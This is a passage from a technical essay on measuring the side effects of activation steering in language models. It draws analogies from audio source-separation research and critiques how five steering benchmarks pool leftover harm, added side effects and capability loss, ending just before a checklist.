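In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) report some of the largest losses. They tested Goodfire's tool Auto Steer, which changes the features associated with a requested behaviour. It gets these features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features. They steered two Llama models towards 14 styles, such as humorous or concise, while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 46.3% in the 8-billion-parameter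 model and from 85.5% to 73.4% in the 70-billion-parameter one. Asking for the style in the prompt did not lower accuracy. They tested only the tool's default strength, which may have been too high for the smaller model, since its coherence fell from 4.57 to 2.24 out of 5.

Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it didn't mark its final answer in the required way, so the scores combine wrong answers with missing ones. If 28% of the smaller model's steered replies had no marked answer, and none of its unsteered replies had this problem, its accuracy on the remaining steered replies would be 64%, the same as without steering. They found a correlation of 0.30 between coherence and accuracy, and concluded that steering disrupts the reasoning itself. But replies without a marked answer were often incoherent, so the scoring rule creates some of this correlation.

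Another of their results suggests that the steered model still had part of the ability. When they added a request for the style to the prompt while using Auto Steer, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 52.9%, and it showed the style more strongly. With steering towards an educational style, accuracy rose from 24.7% to 50.9%. A request to be educational contains no facts about law or astronomy, so the model must still have had access to much of the knowledge it had failed to use.

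In the Herbster study, fixed steering towards compassion reduced MMLU accuracy to below 25% at high coefficients. A model that had lost all its knowledge but still picked one of the four options would score about 25%, so a score well below that probably means some answers were not valid choices.

Several tests can help separate the two cases. The simplest is to count unreadable answers separately and accept any recognisable form of the right answer, as Chen and colleagues did for GSM8K. Researchers could also have the unsteered model extract the final answer from the steered model's reasoning, though they would have to ensure that the unsteered model doesn't solve the problem itself.

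Another option is to ask the model the same question several times. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) takes a model's most likely answer to a factual question, then samples five more with some randomness. It calls a wrong first answer a knowledge-available error if at least one of the other five is right. The paper cautions that this label shows only that the model can produce a correct answer, not that it knows the fact. The test is unsuitable for multiple-choice questions because a model guessing among four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five tries.

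Researchers can also test whether a model recognises a correct response that it fails to produce. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* uses this test to distinguish "can't" from "won't" failures in models that no longer adopt a requested point of view after further training. The model sees the right response beside the alternative, in both orders, and must pick one. The same check would work for steering. Researchers could show a steered model a correct and an incorrect solution to a problem it failed to solve. If it reliably picks the correct one, it has kept some of the relevant ability, although recognising a solution is easier than finding one.

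Using these tests together can considerably change the measured loss. In a hypothetical case, an unsteered model answers 70 of 100 open questions correctly, and steering makes 16 of those answers wrong. Of the 16, six are unreadable, five come out right in another attempt, two are wrong although the model still recognises the right answer, and three fail every test. An ordinary benchmark would show a loss of 16 points. Only the three answers that fail every test are good evidence of lost ability, and the six unreadable ones belong with the added side effects.

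## Which kind of error does the most damage

After measuring a steering method's leftover harm, added side effects and capability loss, a developer still has to decide how much of one to accept to reduce another. Audio researchers face the same decision, and have measured how much each kind of error disturbs speech recognition software and human listeners. The results depend on who is listening and what they want the recording for.

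### Errors that confuse a speech recogniser

Cleaning a noisy recording made with only one microphone can make speech recognition worse, although engineers often do it to reduce the errors that noise causes. Ochiai and colleagues mixed sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal* with equally strong noise from buses, cafés and streets, then cleaned the mixtures with a neural network. Cleaning raised the SDR from 0.2 to 10.5 dB, but it also raised the recogniser's word error rate from 15.9% to 16.6%. The error rate on the original clean speech was 4.4%.

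To find the cause, they split the error in each cleaned recording into its parts and put the recording back together with each part turned up or down:

$$\hat s_{\text{scaled}} = s_{\text{target}} + \omega_I\,e_{\text{interf}} + \omega_N\,e_{\text{noise}} + \omega_A\,e_{\text{artif}}.$$

They varied the $\omega$ for each of the three kinds of error from 0.1 to 1.5, in steps of 0.1, and ran the recogniser on all 3,375 resulting versions of each recording. Turning down the artifacts greatly reduced the word errors. Turning down the leftover noise made relatively little difference, as did turning down the second speaker's voice in recordings that also had one.

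Ochiai and colleagues had expected this because the recogniser was trained on noisy recordings. Leftover noise resembles the noise in those recordings, but artifacts are unfamiliar and vary so much that it is hard to prepare a recogniser for them.

The method, called direct scaling, gives stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes one kind of error at a time. However, the artifact part also includes some damage to the speech, so the experiment can't show whether added sounds or missing speech harmed recognition more. For steering, this leaves open whether added side effects are worse than capability loss.

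### Mixing the noisy recording back in

Direct scaling needs the true speech and noise, so it can't improve an ordinary recording. Ochiai and colleagues found a practical alternative, which is to mix some of the noisy recording $y$ back into the cleaned one:

$$\hat s_{\text{mixed}} = (1-w)\,\hat s + w\,y.$$

With $w = 0.4$, the artifacts shrink to 60% of their amplitude because they exist only in the cleaned recording. The speech is in both recordings, so it keeps roughly its full strength. Some of the noise comes back, but the recogniser can still recognise the speech.

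| | SDR (dB) | SAR (dB) | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy recording | 0.2 | no artifacts | 15.9% |
| Cleaned recording | 10.5 | 11.6 | 16.6% |
| Mixture of the two | 6.3 | 16.7 | 13.0% |

The mixture has far more total error than the cleaned recording, yet the recogniser makes fewer mistakes on it than on either the cleaned or the uncleaned recording. Mixing also lowered the word error rate on real recordings from noisy places, which was 28.7% without cleaning, 31.7% with cleaning and 22.5% for the mixture.

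Another remedy is to give artifacts more weight when training the cleaning network. Ochiai and colleagues multiplied the artifact part by 1.5 in the SDR that the network learns to maximise, so artifact energy counted 2.25 times as much. The resulting network had a slightly lower SDR than one trained on the ordinary SDR (11.3 against 12.0 dB), but also a lower word error rate (13.0% against 14.8%).

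Adding a form of SAR to the training goal was less successful, because the network returned some recordings almost unchanged. The average SAR improved, but the word error rate did not.

The best weights also depend on the recogniser. One trained only on speech cleaned by the same network had an error rate of 12.9% on cleaned speech, and mixing in the noisy recording brought no improvement. Its error rate on the uncleaned recordings was 30.5%, so noise was now the bigger problem. A recogniser trained on both cleaned and uncleaned speech did best on the mixture, with an error rate of 12.3%.

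### What human listeners object to

In *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Audio Source Separation*, Emiya and colleagues asked 20 people to give 80 sounds separate scores for overall quality, preservation of the wanted source, suppression of other sources and absence of artificial noise. They used the ratings to build PEASS, a toolkit that predicts all four scores. PEASS splits the error into parts, estimates how noticeable each part is with a model of human hearing, and converts the estimates into scores with a small neural network. The correlations between its scores and the listeners' ratings were up to 0.5 higher than those of individual older measures.

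That comparison used the ratings PEASS was trained on. *BSS Eval or PEASS?* (Ward, Wierstorf and colleagues, 2018) tested PEASS against ratings from 24 new listeners, who heard singing voices that 21 algorithms had extracted from 16 songs. The PEASS artifact score correlated with their ratings of sound quality at 0.88, compared with 0.65 for SAR. For their ratings of leftover instruments, the PEASS interference score and SIR both correlated at 0.81. The hearing model therefore improved the artifact score but not the interference score.

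Listeners had trouble telling the kinds of error apart. Ward and colleagues asked only about sound quality and interference because people in an earlier experiment had found finer distinctions difficult. Even then, when a voice contained artificial noise but no instruments, listeners were reluctant to say that it had no interference. People who rate steered replies may have similar trouble. If a reply praises a risky plan without mentioning the risk, a rater can't easily tell whether the model is still flattering the user or can no longer identify the risk.

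To find out which errors matter more, Jaffe and Burgoyne (2025), in *Musical Source Separation Bake-Off*, collected 5,889 ratings of vocals, drums, bass and other instruments extracted from 50 songs. They then changed the balance between interference and artifacts in SI-SDR:

$$10\log_{10}\frac{E_T}{E_I^{\,w}\,E_A^{\,1-w}}.$$

At $w=0$ the score depends only on artifacts, and at $w=1$ only on interference. As $w$ rose, the score matched the listeners' ratings less and less closely for everything except bass, where all the systems performed similarly. Artifacts thus influenced the ratings more than interference did. But neither SI-SAR nor SI-SIR predicted preferences well on its own. Given two versions of the same sound, a listener preferred the one with the higher SI-SAR about 61% of the time and the one with the higher SI-SIR about 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

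The artifact part of SI-SDR again includes damage to the wanted sound. In *Evaluation of audio source separation in the context of 3D audio*, Rohr (2015) distinguished this damage from other artifacts by adding controlled amounts of artificial faults to recordings. Damage to the wanted source lowered the ratings most, followed by note beginnings that ended up in the wrong source, and then artificial noise.

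Rohr's listeners heard the extracted source together with the rest of the music, as they would in a film soundtrack. They rated it lower when it was louder or came from a different direction than the rest, probably because the other music then hid fewer of its faults. The same extracted source can therefore be good enough for one use but not for another.

Which error does the most damage also depends on the listener's task. Gupta, Moore and Lerch (2015), in *On the Perceptual Relevance of Objective Source Separation Measures*, had students rate how well singing was isolated from its accompaniment and, separately, how easy the words were to understand. Higher SIR went with better isolation (correlation 0.57) but less understandable words (−0.73), while higher SAR went with worse isolation (−0.33) but more understandable words (0.74).

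Leftover accompaniment is unlikely to make lyrics clearer, so the algorithms that removed more of it probably also did more damage to the voice. The study compared only four algorithms, and its estimates are very uncertain. Its listeners also agreed less about overall quality than about isolation or how clear the lyrics were. Gupta and colleagues suggest that different artifacts may annoy different people. If so, no single set of weights is correct, even for a fixed task.

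### When a score misses what people notice

Weights are of little use if the scores don't reflect what people care about. In *SAM Audio Judge* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 128 raters judged whether all of the wanted sound was present, how well the unwanted sound was removed, and how faithful the result was to the original. All three ratings correlated strongly with overall quality, so it is hard to tell from such ratings how much each one contributes to it.

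The study also included a network trained to estimate SDR without the true sources. For speech, its estimates correlated at 0.92 with the real SDR but only 0.34 with overall quality. They correlated somewhat with the removal of unwanted sound (0.40) and barely with the presence or faithfulness of the wanted sound (0.00 and 0.06). A developer who relied on these estimates could easily miss damage to the wanted sound.

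Scores can also become much worse at predicting listeners' ratings when the technology changes. *Embedding-Based Intrusive Evaluation Metrics for Musical Source Separation Using MERT Representations* (Bereuter and Sontacchi, 2026) compares conventional singing voice separators with newer generative ones, which produce a new version of the voice. The rank correlation between SDR and listeners' ratings was 0.68 for the conventional systems and 0.18 for the generative ones. For SI-SAR, it was 0.69 and 0.11.

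A generated voice can probably sound right without matching the original waveform closely. Comparing the two voices inside a neural network trained on music worked for both kinds of system, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.71. Language models resemble the generative systems in that a good reply can take many forms. A score based on closeness to one reference reply may therefore be a poor measure of quality unless it allows for rewording.

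The perceptual match and separation scores described earlier also compare sounds by their representations inside a neural network. Ivry and colleagues tested the scores against 11,000 existing listener ratings. For mixtures of English speakers, the match score, which measures distortion of the target, had a correlation of 0.86 with the ratings. The separation score, which measures leakage, had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for SAR and 0.56 for SIR.

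These ratings are for overall quality, so they can't confirm that each score tracks its own kind of error. In short stretches of sound, the two scores shared little information. But two quantities can't both correlate so strongly with a third and be unrelated. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their correlations with the ratings, their correlation with each other is at least

$$r_1r_2-\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)},$$

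which is about 0.45 here. Over whole recordings, then, the scores partly rise and fall together. A steering study would have the same problem if it validated a side-effect score against users' overall satisfaction. High agreement would show that the score is useful, but not that it measures side effects in particular.

### Weights for a steered model

The audio results don't show how much weight to give each kind of error in steering. A person asking for advice may tolerate an occasional broken reply, which is easy to notice and regenerate, but be misled by flattery. A program that extracts data from the model's replies may be unaffected by flattery but fail on broken text. Developers therefore need to choose weights for a particular use, or set a loss budget, as Raj did, and remove as much harm as that budget allows.

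Any weighted total should also include the unsteered model as a candidate, since a score for side effects alone always favours it. Take the invented methods A and B from the earlier comparison. Let each point of leftover sycophancy count 1, and each point of lost accuracy or added broken text count $k$. The totals, where lower is better, are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Unsteered}:\quad & 40\\
\text{A}:\quad & 24 + 2k\\
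\text{B}:\quad & 6 + 32k.
\end{aligned}$$

Method B is best if $k$ is below 0.6, method A is best between 0.6 and 8, and not steering at all is best above 8. Readers could apply their own weights if these break-even points were published along with the separate errors, but they can't do so from a single total.

But including the unsteered model can distort a correlation. Ward and colleagues suspect that an earlier audio study found very high agreement between its scores and listeners' ratings partly because it included the unprocessed mixture, which has an extreme SAR. One extreme point can dominate a correlation. Researchers who compare a score for steering's side effects with users' ratings should check whether the two still agree when the unsteered model is left out.

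### A scaling experiment for steering

Researchers can't use direct scaling to find which steering errors do the most damage, because they can't split a reply by projection into a good part and several errors. Instead, they could follow Rohr and add faults deliberately, starting with a set of good replies and replacing a chosen share with sycophantic, broken or incorrect ones. They would vary the share of each fault separately and measure how well people or programs complete a task using the replies.

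Such an experiment needs good reference replies, which could come from paired prompts like those of Herbster and colleagues. Each faulty reply should contain only one kind of fault, so a sycophantic reply has to be fluent and otherwise correct. This will sometimes be impossible, because a reply that agrees with a false claim is both sycophantic and wrong. The faults should resemble those that steering causes, in both kind and severity. The experiment should measure something like the quality of users' decisions, because asking people how much a fault bothers them would miss flattery that they enjoy.

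Combinations of faults also need testing, because one fault can hide another. For instance, a user may ignore flattery in a visibly broken reply. Five levels of each of the three faults give 125 combinations, which is feasible with an automated task but expensive with people.

Scaling inside the model would be closer to the audio method. Suppose an instruction to be frank changes an activation by $\Delta_{\text{prompt}}$, and steering changes it by $\alpha v$. Researchers could project the steering change onto the instruction's effect, call the projection $p$ and the remainder $r$, and run the model with

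$$h' = h + p + \omega r$$

for different values of $\omega$. At $\omega = 1$ this is ordinary steering, and at $\omega = 0$ only the part that matches the instruction is left. If side effects fell with $\omega$ while sycophancy stayed low, the remainder would be a good candidate for their cause.

But the remainder $r$ isn't the same as an error. Shih and colleagues found that steering can succeed through activations that the model doesn't normally use, so removing $r$ might also remove the intended effect. Later layers are nonlinear, so halving $r$ may not halve its effects. The two-part split also doesn't separate added side effects from capability loss.

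### Mixing the unsteered model back in

The mixing remedy is simple enough that one might want to copy it directly by averaging the steered activation with the unsteered one. For additive steering, this achieves nothing new:

$$(1-w)(h+\alpha v)+wh = h+(1-w)\,\alpha v.$$

Mixing part of the unsteered activation back into the steered one is equivalent to steering with a smaller coefficient. For example, a mix of 40% unsteered activation and 60% activation steered with a coefficient of 5 is the same as using a coefficient of 3.

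For directional ablation, the same calculation gives

$$(1-w)\big(h-(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v\big)+wh = h-(1-w)(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v,$$

which removes only part of the component along the direction. With $w=0.4$, the activations (3, 4) and (0.5, 4) from the earlier example become (1.2, 4) and (0.2, 4) instead of (0, 4). This gives ablation an adjustable strength that it otherwise lacks. It may reduce side effects, but it leaves 40% of the sycophancy component in every activation.

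In both cases, mixing only makes the edit smaller, because it happens before any later layer has processed the edit. Researchers could instead run both the steered and unsteered models and average their activations several layers later. The result would generally differ from steering with a smaller coefficient because the layers in between are nonlinear. Whatever the two runs have in common would keep its strength, as the speech does in audio, but anything that only steering produced would shrink, including the intended effect. The average of two natural activations may also be unnatural.

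Mixing whole replies is less promising. Suppose a developer uses method B but takes a random 40% of replies from the unsteered model. Sycophancy would be 19.6%, accuracy 62.8% and broken text 13%. Each figure lies between those of the two models, so any weighted total does too, and the mixture can't score better than the better model. The audio mixture did score better than both of the versions it combined, because each mixed recording combined two versions of the same sentence.

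The closest counterpart for text is to combine the two models' probabilities at every token. There are two obvious ways to do this:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{average}:\quad & (1-w)\,P_{\text{steered}}+w\,P_{\text{unsteered}}\\
\text{weighted product}:\quad & P_{\text{steered}}^{\,1-w}\,P_{\text{unsteered}}^{\,w}\quad\text{(rescaled to add up to 1)}
\end{aligned}$$

If strong steering gives a nonsensical token a probability of 0.2 and the unsteered model gives it 0.0001, the weighted average with $w=0.4$ is still 0.12, and one such token could disrupt the rest of the reply. The weighted product is only about 0.01 before rescaling, so it suppresses the token much more effectively. But it would equally suppress the first word of a frank answer if the unsteered model gave that word a very low probability. Both methods also require running the model twice for every token.

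A more basic reason to doubt that the audio success will carry over is that, in steering, mixing brings back the sycophancy the developer wanted to remove. In audio, mixing helped because the recogniser could tolerate the noise it brought back. A fair test would compare the mixture with ordinary steering at a lower coefficient, chosen so that both leave the same amount of sycophancy, and check which has fewer side effects and loses less capability.

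## How current steering benchmarks report the three errors

Weights and break-even points are useful only if someone has measured the three errors separately. Most developers will rely on a published benchmark for these measurements. For each benchmark, they need to know what reference it uses, which of the errors it measures, whether it combines them into one score, and which results it excludes before scoring.

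### Effectiveness and entanglement

*SteeringSafety*, the benchmark by Siu and colleagues, uses 18 datasets to test nine aspects of behaviour, which they call perspectives. These are refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours such as sycophancy, reasoning, epistemic integrity (rejecting common misconceptions and not distorting a user's text) and normative judgment (moral dilemmas and political leaning). Siu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with five methods. Three of the methods use a mean difference as the steering vector, and two use a principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. In the main experiments, they steered only refusal, bias and hallucination, so sycophancy appears in their results only as a side effect.

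Two scores summarise each experiment. Let $y_d$ be the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$, from 0 to 1, and $y'_d$ the steered model's. With $T$ for the datasets that test the target and $O$ for all the others,

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{effectiveness} &= \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d\in T}\frac{y'_d-y_d}{1-y_d}\\[4pt]
\text{entanglement} &= \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d\in O}(y'_d-y_d)^2}
\end{aligned}$$

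Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves. On a single dataset, the share of the harm that remains is therefore one minus the effectiveness. If steering raises accuracy on a bias test from 80% to 83%, the effectiveness is 15%, and 85% of the original errors remain. In the benchmark, effectiveness against bias stayed below 20% even when steering worked, so more than four fifths of the measured bias remained.

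Relative improvements can make the same results look much better. Two methods raised Llama's accuracy on factual questions about Wikipedia topics by roughly half, but with the settings chosen for these methods, Llama answered only about 11% of the validation questions correctly.

Entanglement includes both of the other errors and is measured relative to the unsteered model. A loss of capability changes it little, because only two of the datasets in the main results test reasoning. (Siu and colleagues separately report a third, for long texts.) When they steer against explicit bias, for example, entanglement includes 16 other datasets. If both reasoning scores fell by 10 points and nothing else changed, entanglement would be only $\sqrt{(10^2+10^2)/16}$, or 3.5 points.

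Squaring also makes chance variation count as entanglement. Each test of social behaviour has about 110 prompts. If steering changes the verdict on ten of them, and each change is equally likely to be for better or worse, the net change will typically be about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ prompts, or 2.9 points. Steering against bias produced an average entanglement of 3.7 points with social behaviours, so chance could explain a good part of it. Siu and colleagues test the change on each dataset for significance, but the pooled score also includes non-significant changes.

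Steering methods are compared by dividing their effectiveness by their entanglement. This ratio can favour a method that does almost nothing. A method with 2% effectiveness and 0.2% entanglement gets a ratio of 10, twice that of a method with 50% effectiveness and 10% entanglement. One of the methods tested reached ratios above 7 when steering against bias in two models, despite low effectiveness.

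The ratio is also misleading when steering makes the target worse, as it did in several of the experiments. With an effectiveness of −4%, the ratio is −1 if entanglement is 4% and −0.5 if entanglement is 8%, so more side effects improve the score.

### Harmful and beneficial changes

In an appendix, Siu and colleagues restore the sign that squaring removes. They write every change $\Delta_d$ so that a negative number is harmful, then square the harmful and beneficial changes separately:

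$$\begin{aligned}
\text{harm}^2 &= \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d\in O}\min(\Delta_d,0)^2\\[4pt]
\text{benefit}^2 &= \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d\in O}\max(\Delta_d,0)^2
\end{aligned}$$

The squares of harm and benefit add up exactly to the square of entanglement, much as the energies of perpendicular parts add up in audio. Suppose three tests change by −6, +3 and 0 points. Squared harm is $36/3 = 12$ and squared benefit is $9/3 = 3$, so squared entanglement is 15. Taking square roots gives 3.5 points of harm, 1.7 of benefit and 3.9 of entanglement. The harmful share is 12 out of 15, or 80%.

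Over all the main experiments, the harmful share was 84.3%, although only 52% of the changes outside the target were harmful. Of those 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful share is higher than 52% because harmful changes were larger on average, and squaring gives large changes more weight.

The harmful share also depends on what the researchers steered. According to their table, the experiments that weakened refusal account for roughly 70% of the total square. Without them, the harmful share would be about 78%. Chance variation, by contrast, probably lowers the share, because it improves and worsens results about equally often.

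The harmful part still combines added side effects with capability loss. But Siu and colleagues list it separately for each perspective, so readers can pick out reasoning themselves. These are some of their results, in percentage points:

| Where the change appeared | Hallucination steering: harm | Benefit | Bias steering: harm | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
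| Social behaviours | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Epistemic integrity | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| Normative judgment | 6.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

The row for normative judgment covers only moral dilemmas, because Siu and colleagues left political leaning out of the split.

Reasoning declined least under both kinds of steering. However, the reasoning tests require a single-letter answer, and Raj found much larger losses when models had to write out solutions to maths problems. The small measured losses may therefore reflect the test format more than how well steering preserves reasoning.

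### What the KL filter removes

The limit of 0.1 that Siu and colleagues set on KL divergence also excludes some settings that work well on the target. For one method that steered Llama against hallucinations that contradict or go beyond a given text, applying the limit left the selected layer unchanged but lowered the selected coefficient from 3 to 1. The validation score fell from 65.5% to 49.3%.

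The filter thus reduces side effects but leaves more of the harm in place. Without it, effectiveness was higher for refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. For explicit bias, the filter made little difference. On Gemma and Qwen, the selected settings were the same with and without it for all five methods.

A third version of the benchmark also drops the filter, but steers only when the activations for a prompt are similar enough to a chosen direction. This version was usually the most effective against hallucination, and it added only a little entanglement. It did worse on bias, because the test prompts resembled ordinary instructions and the method often steered when it shouldn't have. Llama also became more biased and less accurate on moral dilemmas when the researchers steered it against hallucination this way.

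Readers would learn little about the side effects of stronger steering from the filtered results alone. The filter also removed every setting for one combination of method, model and target, so Siu and colleagues left that combination out when they averaged effectiveness.

Scoring rules can also hide errors. Most multiple-choice tests count a reply without a valid letter as a wrong answer. On the reasoning tests, no more than 0.3% of replies were invalid in the filtered experiments. But on the political questions, 66.7% of Llama's replies and 35.1% of Gemma's were invalid. Siu and colleagues therefore scored these questions by which of the two answers had the higher probability. This is a reasonable way to measure political leaning, but it leaves the invalid replies out of the main results. The published counts don't include the unsteered models, so it is unclear how many of the invalid replies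 steering caused.

### Three ratings in one average

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested whether methods can make a model mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while answering an unrelated instruction. They used 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. A language-model judge gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. With $C$, $I$ and $F$ for these ratings, the overall score is their harmonic mean,

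$$\frac{3}{\frac1C+\frac1I+\frac1F},$$

or zero if any rating is zero.

This has a clear advantage over a score for side effects alone. An unsteered model will usually get zero because it doesn't mention the concept, and a model steered so hard that it only repeats the concept will get zero because it ignores the instruction.

The disadvantage is that the formula treats all three ratings alike. A reply with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5 points whether the 1 is for concept, relevance or fluency, even though each weakness would call for a different remedy when steering.

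The lowest possible score above zero is 1, which a reply gets when all three ratings are 1. Mean-difference steering averaged 0.24, so at least 76% of its replies must have scored zero. The average doesn't show how many of these lacked the concept and how many were irrelevant or unreadable. Prompting averaged 0.89, the best result in the benchmark.

Low fluency in *AxBench* corresponds to one of the three errors, an added side effect. A missing concept corresponds to none of them, because *AxBench* adds concepts and there is no harm to remove. *AxBench* also doesn't measure capability loss in the usual sense, because when rating relevance, the judge is instructed to consider only whether the reply is on the same topic, regardless of how informative it is. A reply that names Sydney as the capital of Australia could get full marks for relevance.

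The judge is also imprecise. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.58 between its ratings and those of five people, who each scored 30 replies. The correlation among the people themselves was no higher (0.57).

Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept using five instructions and computed the final score on five others. Testing on new instructions makes the result more trustworthy, but with only five instructions and 14 strengths to choose from, chance will often influence the choice. Wu and colleagues also plotted relevance against the presence of the concept at different strengths. For every method, relevance fell steadily as the strength rose.

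Some of the low scores had little to do with the steering. The benchmark gave features from sparse autoencoders an average of 0.17, far behind the 0.62 of LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to LoRA's performance with features selected and labelled differently, using labelled examples. Wu and colleagues had already suspected that poor labels were part of the problem. If a feature labelled "bridges" actually represents water, steering with it will produce fluent text about water and a concept rating of zero. Separate ratings would distinguish this case from one where the vector has the right concept but ruins the text.

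### Separate scores and separate thresholds

*EasyEdit2* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents software for steering models and evaluating the results. The software can produce the same three ratings as *AxBench*, but the paper's own experiments use simpler measures and don't combine them. These measures include the share of replies that an automatic classifier labels non-toxic and a fluency score based on short sequences of words.

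Current steering benchmarks include results for the unsteered model, so readers can calculate how much harm remains after steering. On Gemma-2-9B, mean-difference steering raised the share of non-toxic replies from 58.3% to 64.7%. The share of toxic replies therefore fell from 41.7% to 35.3%, about 85% of its original level.

Xu and colleagues write that all the steering methods did better than the baseline, which is true of the target behaviour, but some methods also reduced fluency. On Qwen2.5-7B, LM-Steer raised the share of positive replies in a sentiment test from 55.5% to 59.4%, while fluency fell from 5.03 to 3.32. Mean-difference steering raised the share to 66.3% and left fluency almost unchanged at 5.05. A single combined score could have hidden this difference. The experiments did not test capability, and fluency scores don't measure whether a reply is correct.

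Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, set separate requirements for steering methods. They tested four methods on eight behaviours, including sycophancy, in six models. A method has to pass three gates:

- control of the target behaviour on ordinary prompts
- preserved accuracy on four general benchmarks, including MMLU
- continued control when the prompt changes, for example through translation or an added role.

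A good result at one gate can't make up for a failure at another, which suits a developer with firm minimum requirements. But the verdicts are only pass or fail, so a method that barely passes gets the same verdict as one that causes no damage. Ding and colleagues also report the underlying scores, which readers need to distinguish the two.

The researchers fixed one coefficient for each method in advance and used it for every test. This is realistic, because a developer can't choose a new coefficient for every unusual prompt. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, mean-difference steering against hallucination raised the control score from 0.59 to 0.78. When the researchers added a role to the prompt, the steered model scored only 0.67.

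But they choose the coefficient only for its effect on the behaviour, so a method may fail the capability gate even though a slightly smaller coefficient would have passed all three gates. Raj's loss budget avoids this by including capability in the choice.

All these tests are multiple-choice, so broken text and changes of character go unmeasured. The reference for capability is the unsteered model.

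### When gains cancel losses

SteerScope, by Yang and colleagues, covers more kinds of error than the other benchmarks. It compares 19 activation steering methods with two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning, on the same concepts and models as *AxBench*. Five of its eleven side-effect tests mainly measure capability: relevance, language understanding, general knowledge, maths and precise instruction following. The other six cover fluency, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

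For each test, they compute the loss $D_j$ relative to the unsteered model, as a fraction of the test's full scale. The composite score is the plain average:

$$\text{composite side effect} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} D_j.$$

Unlike entanglement, the composite keeps the sign of every change, so gains and losses can cancel. Suppose one test falls by 22 points, another rises by 22, and nine stay the same. The composite is zero, as if steering had changed nothing. Entanglement would be 9.4 points whether the second test rose or fell by 22. Neither score can replace separate lists of the losses and gains.

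The composite also doesn't distinguish capability loss from added side effects. Heyman and Vandeputte's prompt-imitating method, applied at all layers of Gemma-2-9B, raised the concept rating by 1.30 points and had a composite side effect of 0.12. That 0.12 could come from a 26-point drop on each of the five capability tests with no other change, or from a 22-point drop on each of the other six tests alone. Yang and colleagues also publish the separate results, so readers can check which case is closer.

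They also compute the *AxBench* overall score, and their results show that different errors can produce similar totals. The table gives changes from the unsteered Gemma-2-9B on English instructions. All scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Overall gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| One-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
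| RePS | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

RePS learns a steering vector from pairs of better and worse replies, and FLAS trains one network that can steer towards many concepts. Their overall scores are almost equal, but RePS produces more of the concept and loses more relevance. The two prompts differ even more. The one-sentence prompt tells the model to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense, and the model apparently does so.

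Yang and colleagues plot side effects against the presence of the concept at up to 14 steering strengths, rather than testing only one. At both model sizes, no steering method produced more of the concept than the detailed prompt without also producing a larger composite side effect. The plots' 95% intervals reflect the choice of concepts but not randomness in training or in the replies.

One weakness of SteerScope as a model for future reports is that Yang and colleagues choose each method's standard strength on the same instructions they use to score it in English, which they acknowledge may make the results too optimistic. They then keep that strength for the other languages. On Gemma-2-2B, mean-difference steering added the concept equally well in English and in the other four languages (0.31 points each), but the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 points in English to 0.58 in the others,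 which a test of the target behaviour alone would have missed.

The second weakness is the random control, a vector built from randomly grouped training examples. Yang and colleagues did not match it to mean-difference steering for how much each disturbs the model. In English, the random vector lowered Gemma-2-2B's relevance by only 0.01 points, compared with 0.27 for mean-difference steering.

### The benchmarks side by side

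| Benchmark | Reference | Leftover harm | Added side effects | Capability loss | Pooling | Left out before scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SteeringSafety*, Siu and colleagues | Unsteered model; perfect score for the target | Yes, as one minus effectiveness | Safety-related behaviours, but not broken text | Multiple-choice reasoning | Last two errors together, without sign; split by sign in an appendix | Settings with KL above 0.1 |
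| *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues | The judge's instructions | Not applicable; measures whether the concept appears | Fluency | Only relevance to the topic | Harmonic mean of three ratings | All strengths except the best for each concept |
| *EasyEdit2*, Xu and colleagues | Unsteered model | Share of toxic replies | Fluency | No | No | No filter reported |
| *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding and colleagues | Unsteered model | Multiple-choice answers | No | Four general benchmarks | No; separate pass marks | All coefficients except one per method |
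| SteerScope, Yang and colleagues | Unsteered model | Not applicable; measures whether the concept appears | Fluency, bias, truthfulness and refusals | Five tests | Average of eleven losses, with sign | Weak methods, but only from the main plots |

None of these benchmarks reports all three errors separately in its headline results. *SteeringSafety* comes closest for steering that removes harm, since readers can combine its effectiveness score with the figures in its appendix. SteerScope has the better range of side effects and capabilities, but it has no leftover harm to measure because it adds concepts. For changes of character, the cross-effect matrix in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* covers many more behaviours than any of the five benchmarks.

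### What a full report would contain

Researchers who want to distinguish the three errors could use the following checklist. Most of its items already appear in at least one steering study, but none of the five benchmarks includes them all.

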